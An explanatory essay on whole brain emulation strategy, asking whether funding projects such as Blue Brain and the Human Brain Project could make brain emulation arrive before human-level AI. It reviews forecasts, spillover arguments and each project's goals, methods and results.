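# Brain-Simulation Megaprojects and Whether Funders Can Choose Which Technology Arrives First

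## Why some people wanted brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI

Brain-simulation megaprojects are large, long-running research programs that try to reproduce the activity of all or part of a brain on a computer. Two of the best known are the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which began in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. A brain simulation is any computer model that reproduces some brain activity or behavior, whether or not its parts match those of a real brain.

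Governments and private backers have also funded related work, including maps of the brain's wiring, neuromorphic hardware, and brain–computer interfaces. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) and usually communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Brain–computer interfaces link a nervous system to a computer by reading signals from it or writing signals to it. The total since 2005 runs into billions of dollars.

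Most of these backers wanted to understand brains, treat disease or build better computers. A few people who worried about AI thought the research might also make the arrival of machine intelligence safer, if it led to a working software copy of a human mind before anyone built human-level AI by other means. Others in the same circle feared that the research would mostly speed up AI. Both groups assumed that spending can change which technology arrives first, and the programs since 2005 are a chance to check that assumption.

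### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed the strategy behind this hope, which he called differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. It seemed easier to influence how fast different technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive. He therefore advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

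An early version of the argument for brain emulation before AI appears in Bostrom's discussion of nanotechnology. He wanted superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by "uploading" human minds instead of through AI. They have a reason to want nanotechnology sooner, because it would make uploading much easier.

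Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. It suggested delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and favoring three kinds that reduce it: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg gives examples of each in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which builds on that proposal. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, as permissive action links (locks against unauthorized use) do for nuclear weapons. A defensive technology leaves the hazard as it is and limits the damage, as seat belts and airbags do for cars. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels. The nuclear locks are also an example of protection that came late. The United States began adding them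 in the 1960s, when its arsenal and command culture already existed. The military resented them and may have kept the codes set to a string of zeros for years.

Emulating human minds would mainly be another way to get human-level machine intelligence, one that supporters hope would be less risky than AI. Emulated researchers might also help make later AI safe.

Bostrom thinks most things will be invented eventually. Under his technology completion conjecture, as Sandberg reports it, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort never effectively stops. For example, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. The conjecture covers only significant capabilities, since there are far more conceivable machines than anyone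 could ever build. If it is right, early accidents of invention make no lasting difference to what people can do over the whole span of history, so it may seem odd to care which technology arrives first.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive can make a lasting difference to who survives. If a hazard arrives ten years before its remedy, people are exposed for ten years, and some damage is permanent. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which did not have to come after long ocean voyages. If people had invented them earlier, vaccines could have prevented the pandemics that followed European ships to the Americas. Technologies that arrive early also attract investment, set standards and shape the regulations that apply to later ones. The order can often be changed, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and some, such as semaphore signaling, could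 have appeared long before anyone tried to develop them.

Sandberg also expects the strategy to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the hazard, people can judge its effects, it improves on an existing technical core, and research funding can influence its development. Emulation does badly by most of these standards. It is a general-purpose technology, a kind whose effects Sandberg calls unpredictable, and its technical core did not exist when people began to recommend it.

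Sandberg also argues in his chapter that a good protective project needs only one willing funder, so it can go ahead even if every other funder wrongly turns it down. The same is true of a harmful project, so the chance that somebody backs one by mistake grows with the number of independent funders. Whether this is an advantage or a problem for emulation research depends on whether the research does good on balance, which is the point in dispute.

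### What an emulation would need

Most later discussion starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford with experts on neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. *Whole Brain Emulation* describes the technology as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

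The word "emulation" comes from computer science, and the roadmap distinguishes it from simulation. Suppose a system's state x changes over time according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and the system produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance, even if its state changes by a different rule. It emulates the first only if its internal rule of change is also f, up to a relabeling of states.

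Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy behaves in a way the original might have.

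Three things have to come together for this.

One is scanning. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014), written for general readers, outlines a procedure in which technicians would preserve a brain by freezing or vitrifying it, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then trace the cells and extract a connectome, a map of the synaptic connections between neurons. Such software sometimes joins separate cells or loses a thin branch, and correcting these errors is called proofreading.

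A map of this kind is static. To run it, the builders need to know how each type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and the rules of plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns. A copy without plasticity might react to the world for a while, but it could not learn from it as a person does.

The last requirement is computing power, and nobody knows how much is needed. The amount depends on whether it is enough to model whole neurons or the model must also include the molecules inside them.

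Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it produces intelligence. A complete database of its parts and the local rules for how they change from one moment to the next would be enough, much as a programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without knowing how its games work. This is a hypothesis, and the local rules may be very hard to discover. Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that much of the brain's information processing happens below the level of the cell. On that view, emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes that can observe living synapses at work, in large numbers.

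Neuromorphic AI is built from principles learned from the brain, without copying any particular brain. Bostrom imagines programmers learning a few more of the brain's basic tricks and building something from them, without having to get the biology right. A third route is what Eth calls "de novo" AI, which engineers design from scratch without reference to brains. In practice, the distinction between neuromorphic and de novo AI is not sharp. Bostrom's list of things already known about the brain includes that it is a neural network and that it learns by reinforcement, and both descriptions also fit much of modern AI.

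It is hard to fund brain emulation or neuromorphic AI without also advancing the other, because the two share so much. According to Eth, both need neuroscience and computer hardware, but emulation needs more hardware and more detail about the brain, while neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding. Research that produces the detail will usually produce some of the understanding too.

### The case for emulation first

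Supporters of emulation mostly argue from the difficulty of giving an AI good values. Its programmers must somehow get it to care about things like fairness and happiness, which nobody knows how to specify. An emulation of a decent person would already have that person's values. Eth adds that small errors should matter less in an emulation, because brains tolerate small disturbances, and that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen one for antisocial tendencies, whereas nobody has comparable experience with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

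The other main argument is that emulation would bring change more gradually. A newly emulated person would be about as capable as any other person, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world. A brain's tangled architecture should also make it slow to improve. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation looks safer the sooner it comes, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. They worry more about computer security, because emulation could destabilize relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

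Emulation uses computers less efficiently than AI can, so there might be less spare hardware for the new minds to run on. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) still found it unclear why emulation should bring a slower takeoff.

Emulations might also help with the more powerful AI that would follow them. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon 2011) describes three ways they could do so ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities). People could use existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions for them. Emulations running fast and in many copies could monitor less humanlike systems. And with more thinking time available, researchers could rely on theory where they would otherwise have used brute computing power. Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority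 of participants thought emulation would be the safer route. People who attend such workshops are not a random sample, but the result shows how widely this community held the view.

How reassuring this is depends on who gets emulated and who owns the computers, because "human values by construction" means the values of the particular people copied, under particular incentives. Eth expects the public to prefer ethical candidates but concedes there is a difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which firms copy whichever emulated workers earn the most. In that future, market pressure would outweigh any concern for ethics, and competition might tempt firms to skip precautions when they build AI.

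### Spillover and the second transition

Bostrom's main objection in *Superintelligence* is that pushing for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead, even if emulation would be the best technology to have first. Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three routes because it would be messier than designed AI and would lack the human character of an emulation. In the article for general readers, Bostrom expected that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it yielded even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Spillover here means progress that a program causes in a technology other than the one its funders paid to advance.

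An emulation needs all its parts, and a brain model with nine tenths of the necessary knowledge may do nothing useful as a mind, whereas an AI designer can use a single good idea and ignore the rest. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the range in which partial progress is harmful at anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems solved. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom had counted partial results among the reasons to work on emulation, because they would make useful neuromorphic engineering possible, including for AI.

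Not everyone accepted that neuromorphic AI would come first. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that having model neurons brings you only about as close to neuromorphic AI as having transistors brings you to ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain offers a working example of how to put them together, and that researchers will probably be able to simulate its simpler subsystems long before the whole. The reply seems right that work on brain emulation helps neuromorphic AI, but it doesn't show how much, since researchers can map a brain region well without learning anything new about designing AI.

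*Superintelligence* raises a further objection that applies even if the push succeeds. AI is ultimately the more powerful technology, so a world that had safely handled the arrival of emulations would still have to face the arrival of AI, making two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth answers that the number of transitions matters less than how well prepared people are for the worst of them, and that a team of fast, capable emulations would be more likely than biological humans to build AI safely. But because of the spillover objection, Eth considers speeding up emulation good only if it gains on neuromorphic AI, so that the chance of neuromorphic AI arriving first does not rise.

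A small calculation shows how the objections interact. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that designed AI will arrive first if nobody intervenes, and that the chances of a good outcome are these:

| What arrives first | Chance of a good outcome (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Emulation, followed by AI | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% |
| Designed AI | 50% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 30% |

The top row has two factors because there are two transitions, with a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of emulations and then a 70% chance of surviving the arrival of AI with their help. Suppose a funder pushes emulation research hard enough that designed AI no longer arrives first, and let s be the chance that neuromorphic AI arrives first instead of emulation. The chance of a good outcome becomes 0.63(1 − s) + 0.30s, or 0.63 − 0.33s, which exceeds 50% only if s is below about 39%. The push raises the chance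 of a good outcome by about six percentage points if s is 20%, and lowers it by about seven if s is 60%.

The second-transition objection applies to the top row. If emulations did nothing to make later AI safer, that row's value would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and the push would do harm even with no spillover. To break even, emulations would have to raise the chance of surviving the arrival of AI from 50% to about 56%.

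So far the example assumes that the push changes which technology arrives first. If it does so only one time in twenty, with spillover at the favorable 20%, the expected gain shrinks to about a third of a percentage point. Spillover can still do harm in the other nineteen cases by bringing AI forward a little and leaving less time to prepare. If that harm is one percentage point each time, the push does more harm than good.

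### What the early forecasts said

In 2008, emulation seemed more predictable than AI to some people. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal, which engineers could apparently reach by extending existing methods, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success. They called their roadmap a first draft and stressed how speculative much of it was.

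By 2011 people working on AI risk had become more cautious. That year the Singularity Institute, a Californian organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop after its annual summit and asked participants for probabilities. The LessWrong discussion of *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes the resulting report. The group gave a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first, and judged neuromorphic AI likely to arrive before emulation. Its best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because doing so would if anything bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The group used timing as a tiebreaker, so the other considerations must have looked fairly evenly balanced. According to the report, the way these opinions were gathered had many shortcomings.

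This is consistent with the 2009 poll, because a person can believe both that emulation would be safer to have first and that funding it is a mistake.

The most explicit forecast is Sandberg's. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a computer to draw random values for everything uncertain, recorded the date that resulted, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each run combines its components by a simple rule:

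T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

In the model, emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. For hardware, the model randomly draws the level of detail the emulation must reach, a computing budget between one million and one billion dollars, and a future price curve for computing that eventually levels off. Hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing for that level of detail. Serious work on scanning begins within 30 years and then takes about ten years, with a spread of ten. Work on neuroscience begins at the same time but has a spread of 30 years, because Sandberg considered it the hardest part to estimate.

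Among the runs in which emulation arrives, a quarter produce it before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. The chance that it arrives before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all runs, computers never become good enough.

Sandberg told readers to take the results with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses. The predicted bottleneck depends more on the choice of historical computing data than the predicted date does. Using a second dataset moves the median only from 2064 to 2059, but neuroscience becomes the bottleneck in 51% of cases, and computers fall short in about half of all runs.

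For a funder, the bottleneck may matter more than the date. The model dates emulation by whichever of its three components arrives last, so speeding up either of the others does not bring emulation closer. If hardware comes last, AI researchers could use the advances in scanning and neuroscience before emulation is possible, which is a specific form of the spillover worry. This is an inference from the model's structure, since the model does not include AI. The bottleneck also affects how gradual the transition would be. Sandberg notes that if neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of apparent stagnation, when there is already enough computing power to run huge numbers of emulations at once. That would remove much of the reason to expect a gentle transition.

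In 2014, the published median forecasts already put human-level AI before emulation. Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, fourteen years before Sandberg's median for emulation. The gap is rough because the two figures come from different methods, but anyone hoping to put emulation first had to speed it up by roughly that much more than they sped up AI. Human-level AI is now expected much sooner, while researchers have so far only attempted to emulate the nervous systems of small animals such as worms and flies. The shorter AI forecasts have made putting emulation first more urgent to some supporters of the idea. The announcement for the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) raised the possibility of speeding up emulation to produce "a differential technology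 development re-ordering".

### Three questions for each program

None of these forecasts could draw on the results of the big programs, most of which had barely started. Their record can now supply some of the missing evidence, provided one asks the same things of each:

1. **Did it get what it aimed at?** The standard is the goal the program announced when it asked for money. A large brain simulation may be a real achievement and still bring whole brain emulation no closer.

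2. **Did anything arrive sooner because of it?** This calls for a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the program, and the program's effect is the difference. Spillover into AI counts here, as do tools that other researchers would have built a year later anyway.

3. **Did the arrival order change?** Arrival order is the sequence in which competing or interacting technologies become usable. A program could bring brain scanning forward by a decade and leave that sequence exactly as it was, if AI was more than a decade ahead.

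## Blue Brain: building cortex in software from measured parts, 2005–2024

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind Blue Brain, joined the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) in 2002. He and his students had been collecting measurements of rat cortex since the 1990s, according to Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*. Patrick Aebischer, the university's president, recalled that Markram "gave us an excuse to buy a Blue Gene", IBM's new machine for large simulations. EPFL and IBM signed their agreement in June 2005.

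The Swiss federal government funded the Blue Brain Project until it closed at the end of 2024. Its closing summary gives no total cost, but its *Press Resources* page reports more than 350 employees over the project's lifetime.

### A human brain within ten years

At first Markram was cautious about dates. In a May 2006 talk, reported in Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said the eventual goal was a biologically accurate software replica of the human brain, and that the project was "probably going to outlive all of us". The first phase was to model one neocortical column of a rat, a cylinder of about 10,000 neurons that he took to be a repeating unit of the cortex. He expected this phase to take up to two more years. The team announced an initial version in November 2007.

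In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at the TEDGlobal conference, Markram (2009) said, "Our mission is to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain." He described the human neocortex as about a million columns packed together and said that simulating its activity took only a handful of equations and a very big computer, which implied that most of the remaining work was scaling up. He ended by saying "We can do it within 10 years" and promised that, if the team succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to them.

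The promise became vaguer in the summary of Markram's (2012) *Scientific American* article, which gave the date as 2020 and said that digital brains "may" by then represent anything from a single cell to the whole brain. Meanwhile, he had helped persuade the European Commission to fund the Human Brain Project, whose 2010 proposal included simulating a whole human brain. Blue Brain itself ended with the narrower aim of building the first biologically detailed simulations of a mouse brain. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the human brain's roughly 86 billion.

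### How the team built a piece of cortex

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the method for digitally reconstructing a small block of tissue from the hind-limb sensory area of a two-week-old rat's cortex.

The team started with the shapes of neurons. They had recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 were stained clearly enough for experts to classify, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. Together with earlier studies, this gave 55 types of shape. Slicing cuts off branches, so software rebuilt the missing ends, then made many copies of each cell with slightly different branch angles and lengths. For a few rare types without a usable tracing, the team borrowed similar cells from neighboring layers.

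Next, the team had to place the cells. Published densities differed by a factor of two, so the team made new counts in six animals and found about 108,700 neurons per cubic millimeter. This area of rat cortex has no visible columns, contrary to the picture Markram gave in 2009, so the team chose its own boundary, a radius of 210 micrometers. At that radius, the dendrites (the branches that receive signals) reach nearly their full density in the middle of the block. The cortex there is about 2.08 millimeters thick, so the block's volume is π × 0.21² × 2.08 ≈ 0.29 cubic millimeters. At the measured density, it holds about 31,000 neurons.

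Nobody had a connectome of this tissue, so the team predicted one. Once the cells were in place, their axons (the branches that send signals) came close enough to dendrites to form a synapse at about 638 million points, called touches. Real neurons form synapses at only a small share of such points. The software therefore deleted some touches at random, then deleted connections between pairs of cells that had too few touches, and then deleted more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons was realistic. About 36.7 million synapses remained, roughly one for every seventeen touches.

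The wiring is the largest inference in the model. The team could check the total number of synapses against a parallel electron microscopy study. They predicted 184 million in the block, including those from fibers that enter from elsewhere, and the study estimated 182 million for a comparable volume. The totals are close, but two circuits with the same number of synapses can be wired completely differently. About a fifth of the predicted synapses came from neurons inside the block. The others belonged to axons from the rest of the brain, which the model did not contain.

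Each cell also needed electrical behavior. The team applied a standard set of current pulses to more than 3,900 real neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns, which combined with the 55 shapes to give 207 types of neuron. To reproduce these patterns, the software divided each model neuron into short compartments and solved an equation of this kind for each one:

C · dV/dt = −Σ gᵢ(V, t) · (V − Eᵢ) + I

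Here V is the voltage across the cell membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current arriving from synapses and neighboring compartments. Each gᵢ is the conductance of one class of ion channel, a pore that opens and closes as the voltage changes, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which current through that channel stops. The team knew how 13 classes of channel behave but not their density along each type of neuron. A search program tried different densities until the model cell fired like the recorded ones. The team then tested the models with new stimuli and kept about 40% of them.

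The last ingredient was the strength of the synapses, for which the team had the least data. Nobody had measured the strength of the vast majority of the block's 1,941 kinds of connection between cell types, so the team used averages for broad classes, such as connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells. The team also had to correct the published measurements, roughly tripling the excitatory strengths and doubling the inhibitory ones, because the model cells otherwise responded too weakly. For ten kinds of connection that the team had not used to set the strengths, predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.6, which means that a straight-line fit accounts for a little over a third of the variation.

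### What the 2015 model showed

When the team ran the model, all 55 types of cell became active and produced slow waves of firing that began in layer 5 of the cortex and spread to the other layers. A virtual slice made of seven such blocks, with about 140,000 neurons, produced the same bursts roughly once a second. The researchers also found a sharp transition between synchronized and irregular activity. They reported that their simulations matched a range of experiments on slices and live animals without any parameter tuning. They had adjusted channels and synapses to match recordings from single cells and pairs, but they said they had not then adjusted the network to get the network results. That is a real achievement for a model with so many parts.

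Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, thought the model was far more complex than the phenomena it captured and fell well short of explaining anything interesting about biological function. His group had published a simulation called Spaun in 2012, with 2.5 million much simpler neurons. In a book extract published as Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had earlier accepted that Blue Brain's neurons were more faithful than those of rival simulations, but objected that the project had no well-defined criterion for success.

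The model's successes are also less specific than they seem. Javier DeFelipe, a senior member of the 2015 team, points out in *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* that a model of the hind-limb area of young rat cortex reproduced findings from adult animals, other cortical regions and other species. The team took this as a sign that the findings come from basic features shared by all such circuits. That may be right, but findings that the model can reproduce across ages, regions and species can't depend much on the details that made it so expensive to build, so matching them is a weak test of whether those details are correct.

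Markram replied that the model was an imperfect first draft that would improve as experimenters supplied more data. The draft left out plasticity, blood vessels and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. According to its *Timeline and Achievements*, the Blue Brain Project published a reconstruction of glia and blood vessels in 2021 and, in 2022, a model of synaptic plasticity that captured the varied behavior of the cortex's pyramidal cells with one set of parameters.

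### What existed when the project closed

In 2019, the year for which the hologram had been promised, Blue Brain published rules for how neurons connect across the mouse neocortex. The team used them to generate a statistical sample of what the wiring might look like, with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. In 2023 it released a model of part of the mouse thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, with 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses. The model reproduced several findings about activity in wakefulness and sleep. The same year, the team released a model of rat somatosensory cortex with more than 4 million detailed neurons, over a hundred times as many as its 2015 model.

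The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines the project's success in 2024 as having overcome most of the major obstacles to semi-automatically reconstructing mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. The models were detailed for most of the mouse brain and simplified for less well-known areas. They represented an average animal, and the project explicitly denied that they were exact copies of any specific brain.

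An average brain has nobody's memories or values in it, which matters to anyone who hoped emulations would inherit a decent person's values. Better data of the same kind would produce a more accurate average. Copying an individual requires measuring that individual's wiring, a different research program that Blue Brain's method was designed to avoid. The team says its wiring algorithm needs millions of times less data than purely experimental methods.

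The project also did not show that a simulated whole brain behaves like a real one. In *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, it lists the validation of digital brain tissue, but the three papers given for this cover the 2015 block, the larger rat cortex and a region of the rat hippocampus. The project claimed only an initial draft of part of the human brain. Its headline totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses probably come from different models, although together they suggest a complete mouse brain. The synapse total is the same as the 2019 figure for the neocortex alone.

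Blue Brain did leave a large stock of tools and data. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) lists more than 5,000 traced neurons and 100,000 electrical recordings, in a petabyte of material packaged for other researchers. The team also modernized NEURON, one of the most widely used programs for simulating nerve cells. Some of Blue Brain's tools were in use elsewhere by 2016, when the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, released 40 neuron models it had made with them.

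A nonprofit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, took over the platform in March 2025 and offers virtual laboratories where users can build and run brain models. Researchers have continued to publish the project's science since it ended. The larger rat cortex model appeared in journal form in January 2026, in papers on its anatomy by Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) and its physiology by Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026).

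Markram also has an AI company, inait, which aims to turn what he learned from brain simulation into commercial AI. If it succeeds, the result would be neuromorphic AI, a clear case of the spillover that Bostrom feared. Blue Brain's own record shows little sign of such spillover, and none of its 14 scientific milestones is an advance in AI. Progress in AI did help brain simulation, because the project used AI to extract facts from neuroscience papers.

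### Was computing power the limit, or data?

In 2009 Markram's plan seemed to depend mainly on bigger computers. Those computers now exist, so we can see what they can do when the data are not much better.

In November 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulated cortex has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* says that the cell properties and layout came from the institute's own databases, and that the US BRAIN Initiative supported the work. The team used the institute's modeling toolkit and a simulator called Neulite. Because the team had its own data and software, such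 a model would probably have appeared without Blue Brain, though perhaps later.

Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that even much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also said that a model of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine. But the cortex model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave) and very detailed sensory input. Arkhipov said that modeling all three would require much more data than anyone has, and that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

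*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scale simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. TED's description of Markram's 2009 talk gave the same number of synapses for the human brain. In that narrow sense, somebody has built what he promised, about seven years late, but the source of the wiring limits the comparison.

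| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | Predicted from where traced branches touch |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Databases of cell types and of connections between regions |
| CerebroSim, human brain (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | MRI scans of living tissue |

An MRI scan shows the brain as small cubes, each containing many thousands of neurons, and cannot show a single synapse. Feng and colleagues list the scarcity of high-resolution data as the first obstacle to whole-brain simulation. Even for the mouse cortex, modelers have no agreed set of numbers to use. Blue Brain's 2019 wiring has about 8,800 synapses per neuron, and the Fugaku model has about 2,900. Some of the difference may come from simplifying the model to suit the computer, but with a measured connectome,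 the models could differ much less.

Computing power still limits simulation of a human brain at Blue Brain's level of detail. Markram said in 2015 that the rat model ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds. If he meant 25 microseconds of brain activity, running the model in real time takes 4 × 10¹³ calculations per second. A human brain has about 2.7 million times as many neurons as the model, which raises the requirement to roughly 10²⁰ per second, or 40 times LineShine's theoretical peak. Markram's estimate for a human brain was several hundred times higher than this requirement. In practice, such programs reach only a small fraction of a machine's peak because moving spikes and synapse data takes so much of the running time.

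For the mouse, though, researchers have enough computing power but too few measurements. Markram's group collected data for about two decades before publishing a model of one small block of rat cortex, and Blue Brain's atlas divides the mouse brain into 737 regions. Researchers have since begun to map neural wiring directly, most prominently in the MICrONS project on mouse cortex.

CerebroSim also shows how a simulation can grow without new knowledge of the brain. It saves memory by regenerating synapses with a fixed procedure as needed, rather than storing them all. This works well for synapses that were originally generated by a general rule. A brain that learns changes its synapses individually, so a simulation of it would have to store those changes, and emulating a particular person would require measuring them first.

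## The Human Brain Project: Europe's plan to simulate a human brain, 2013–2023

While Blue Brain was still modeling a small piece of rat cortex, Markram was asking the European Commission to fund a simulation of a human brain. The Commission had opened a competition in July 2010 for "flagships", ten-year research programs with budgets of up to €1 billion each. In January 2013 it chose Markram's proposal from six finalists, along with a program on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The Human Brain Project started that October, led by Markram and coordinated by EPFL.

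### Two versions of the goal

The public heard Markram's version. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* (2012), he wrote that a first simulated human brain might be possible around 2020, when supercomputers would reach a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second. Researchers would book time on the virtual brain, as astronomers do on large telescopes, and the builders would keep adding detail until it was accurate from the whole brain down to its molecules. He cautioned that even those computers could not simulate every molecule, that the first models would not develop as a child's brain does, and that the real test would come when a virtual brain controlled a virtual body. He expected funding to be the main limit.

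After the project began, he still said it could simulate the human brain at the cellular level within a decade, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted in August 2023.

The official plan was more modest. In its 2012 report to the Commission, the consortium said its purpose was to "lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research based on information and communication technology. The full statement, which appears in the project's 2023 final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, also mentions a new understanding of the brain, new treatments and new brain-like computers, but not a simulated human brain.

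The grant agreement went somewhat further. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research grants, gives the project's most distant aim as emulating the brain's "computational capabilities". For the first phase, however, brain simulation was only one of six computing platforms the agreement called for. The others covered brain data, supercomputing, medical data, neuromorphic computing and robots controlled by brain models.

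A sufficiently capable neuromorphic AI could emulate what a brain can compute without being a whole brain emulation. Anyone who hoped the flagship would help emulation arrive before AI was therefore relying on a program that had also openly promised to advance the neuromorphic route, which Bostrom considered the most dangerous.

### Who was supposed to pay

The €1 billion was a target. Frégnac and Laurent, two neuroscientists who had joined the project, explained in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that only about €430 million was to come from the Commission, for a "core team". Scientists across Europe would have to raise the rest through grants from national, regional and private funders, and the project's managers would then decide whether to accept them as partners. Frégnac and Laurent called this part of the budget "entirely hypothetical".

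They were right to doubt it. By its end, the project had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The EU paid most of what it had planned to, while the partners supplied about €200 million of the €500 million or more expected from them. (The Commission's later assessment describes the whole €607 million as EU money, but according to the project's final report, it includes partner contributions.) The partners' reluctance was already clear in 2015, when Research Professional News reported that a review had found pressure on the budget from reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies that did not want to take part.

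The project also had to divide its money among 155 institutions in 19 countries, so €607 million over ten years averaged less than €400,000 a year for each. Laboratories competed for grants in each of four phases, which lasted between two and three and a half years, and the consortium and the Commission had to agree again on the project's purpose at every new phase. The Human Brain Project had inherited Blue Brain's goal but not its chain of command. Blue Brain had one university, one main funder and one director for most of its life.

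### The revolt of 2014

The consortium combined two groups with different ideas. One had formed around Blue Brain, and the other had worked together for years on smaller EU projects such as FACETS and BrainScaleS. Researchers in those projects took principles from experiments, turned them into equations and built circuits that followed them. A member of the second group describes this history in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, a response to a documentary about Markram. Frégnac, who also belonged to the second group, wrote with Laurent that neuroscientists had joined despite disagreeing with "certain promises used to sell it", because another opportunity of that size seemed unlikely and they trusted that the group would work out the details together.

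In April 2014 the project's leaders announced their plans for the second phase. An executive committee of three people, two of them from EPFL, ran the project at the time. The plan greatly reduced experimental neuroscience, ended research on monkeys, and dissolved the program in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce perception, memory and thought. The 18 laboratory heads in that program, including its director, resigned. Markram has said the quarrel was about how to divide the money. Frégnac and Laurent thought the remaining goals looked like "a costly expansion of the Blue Brain Project".

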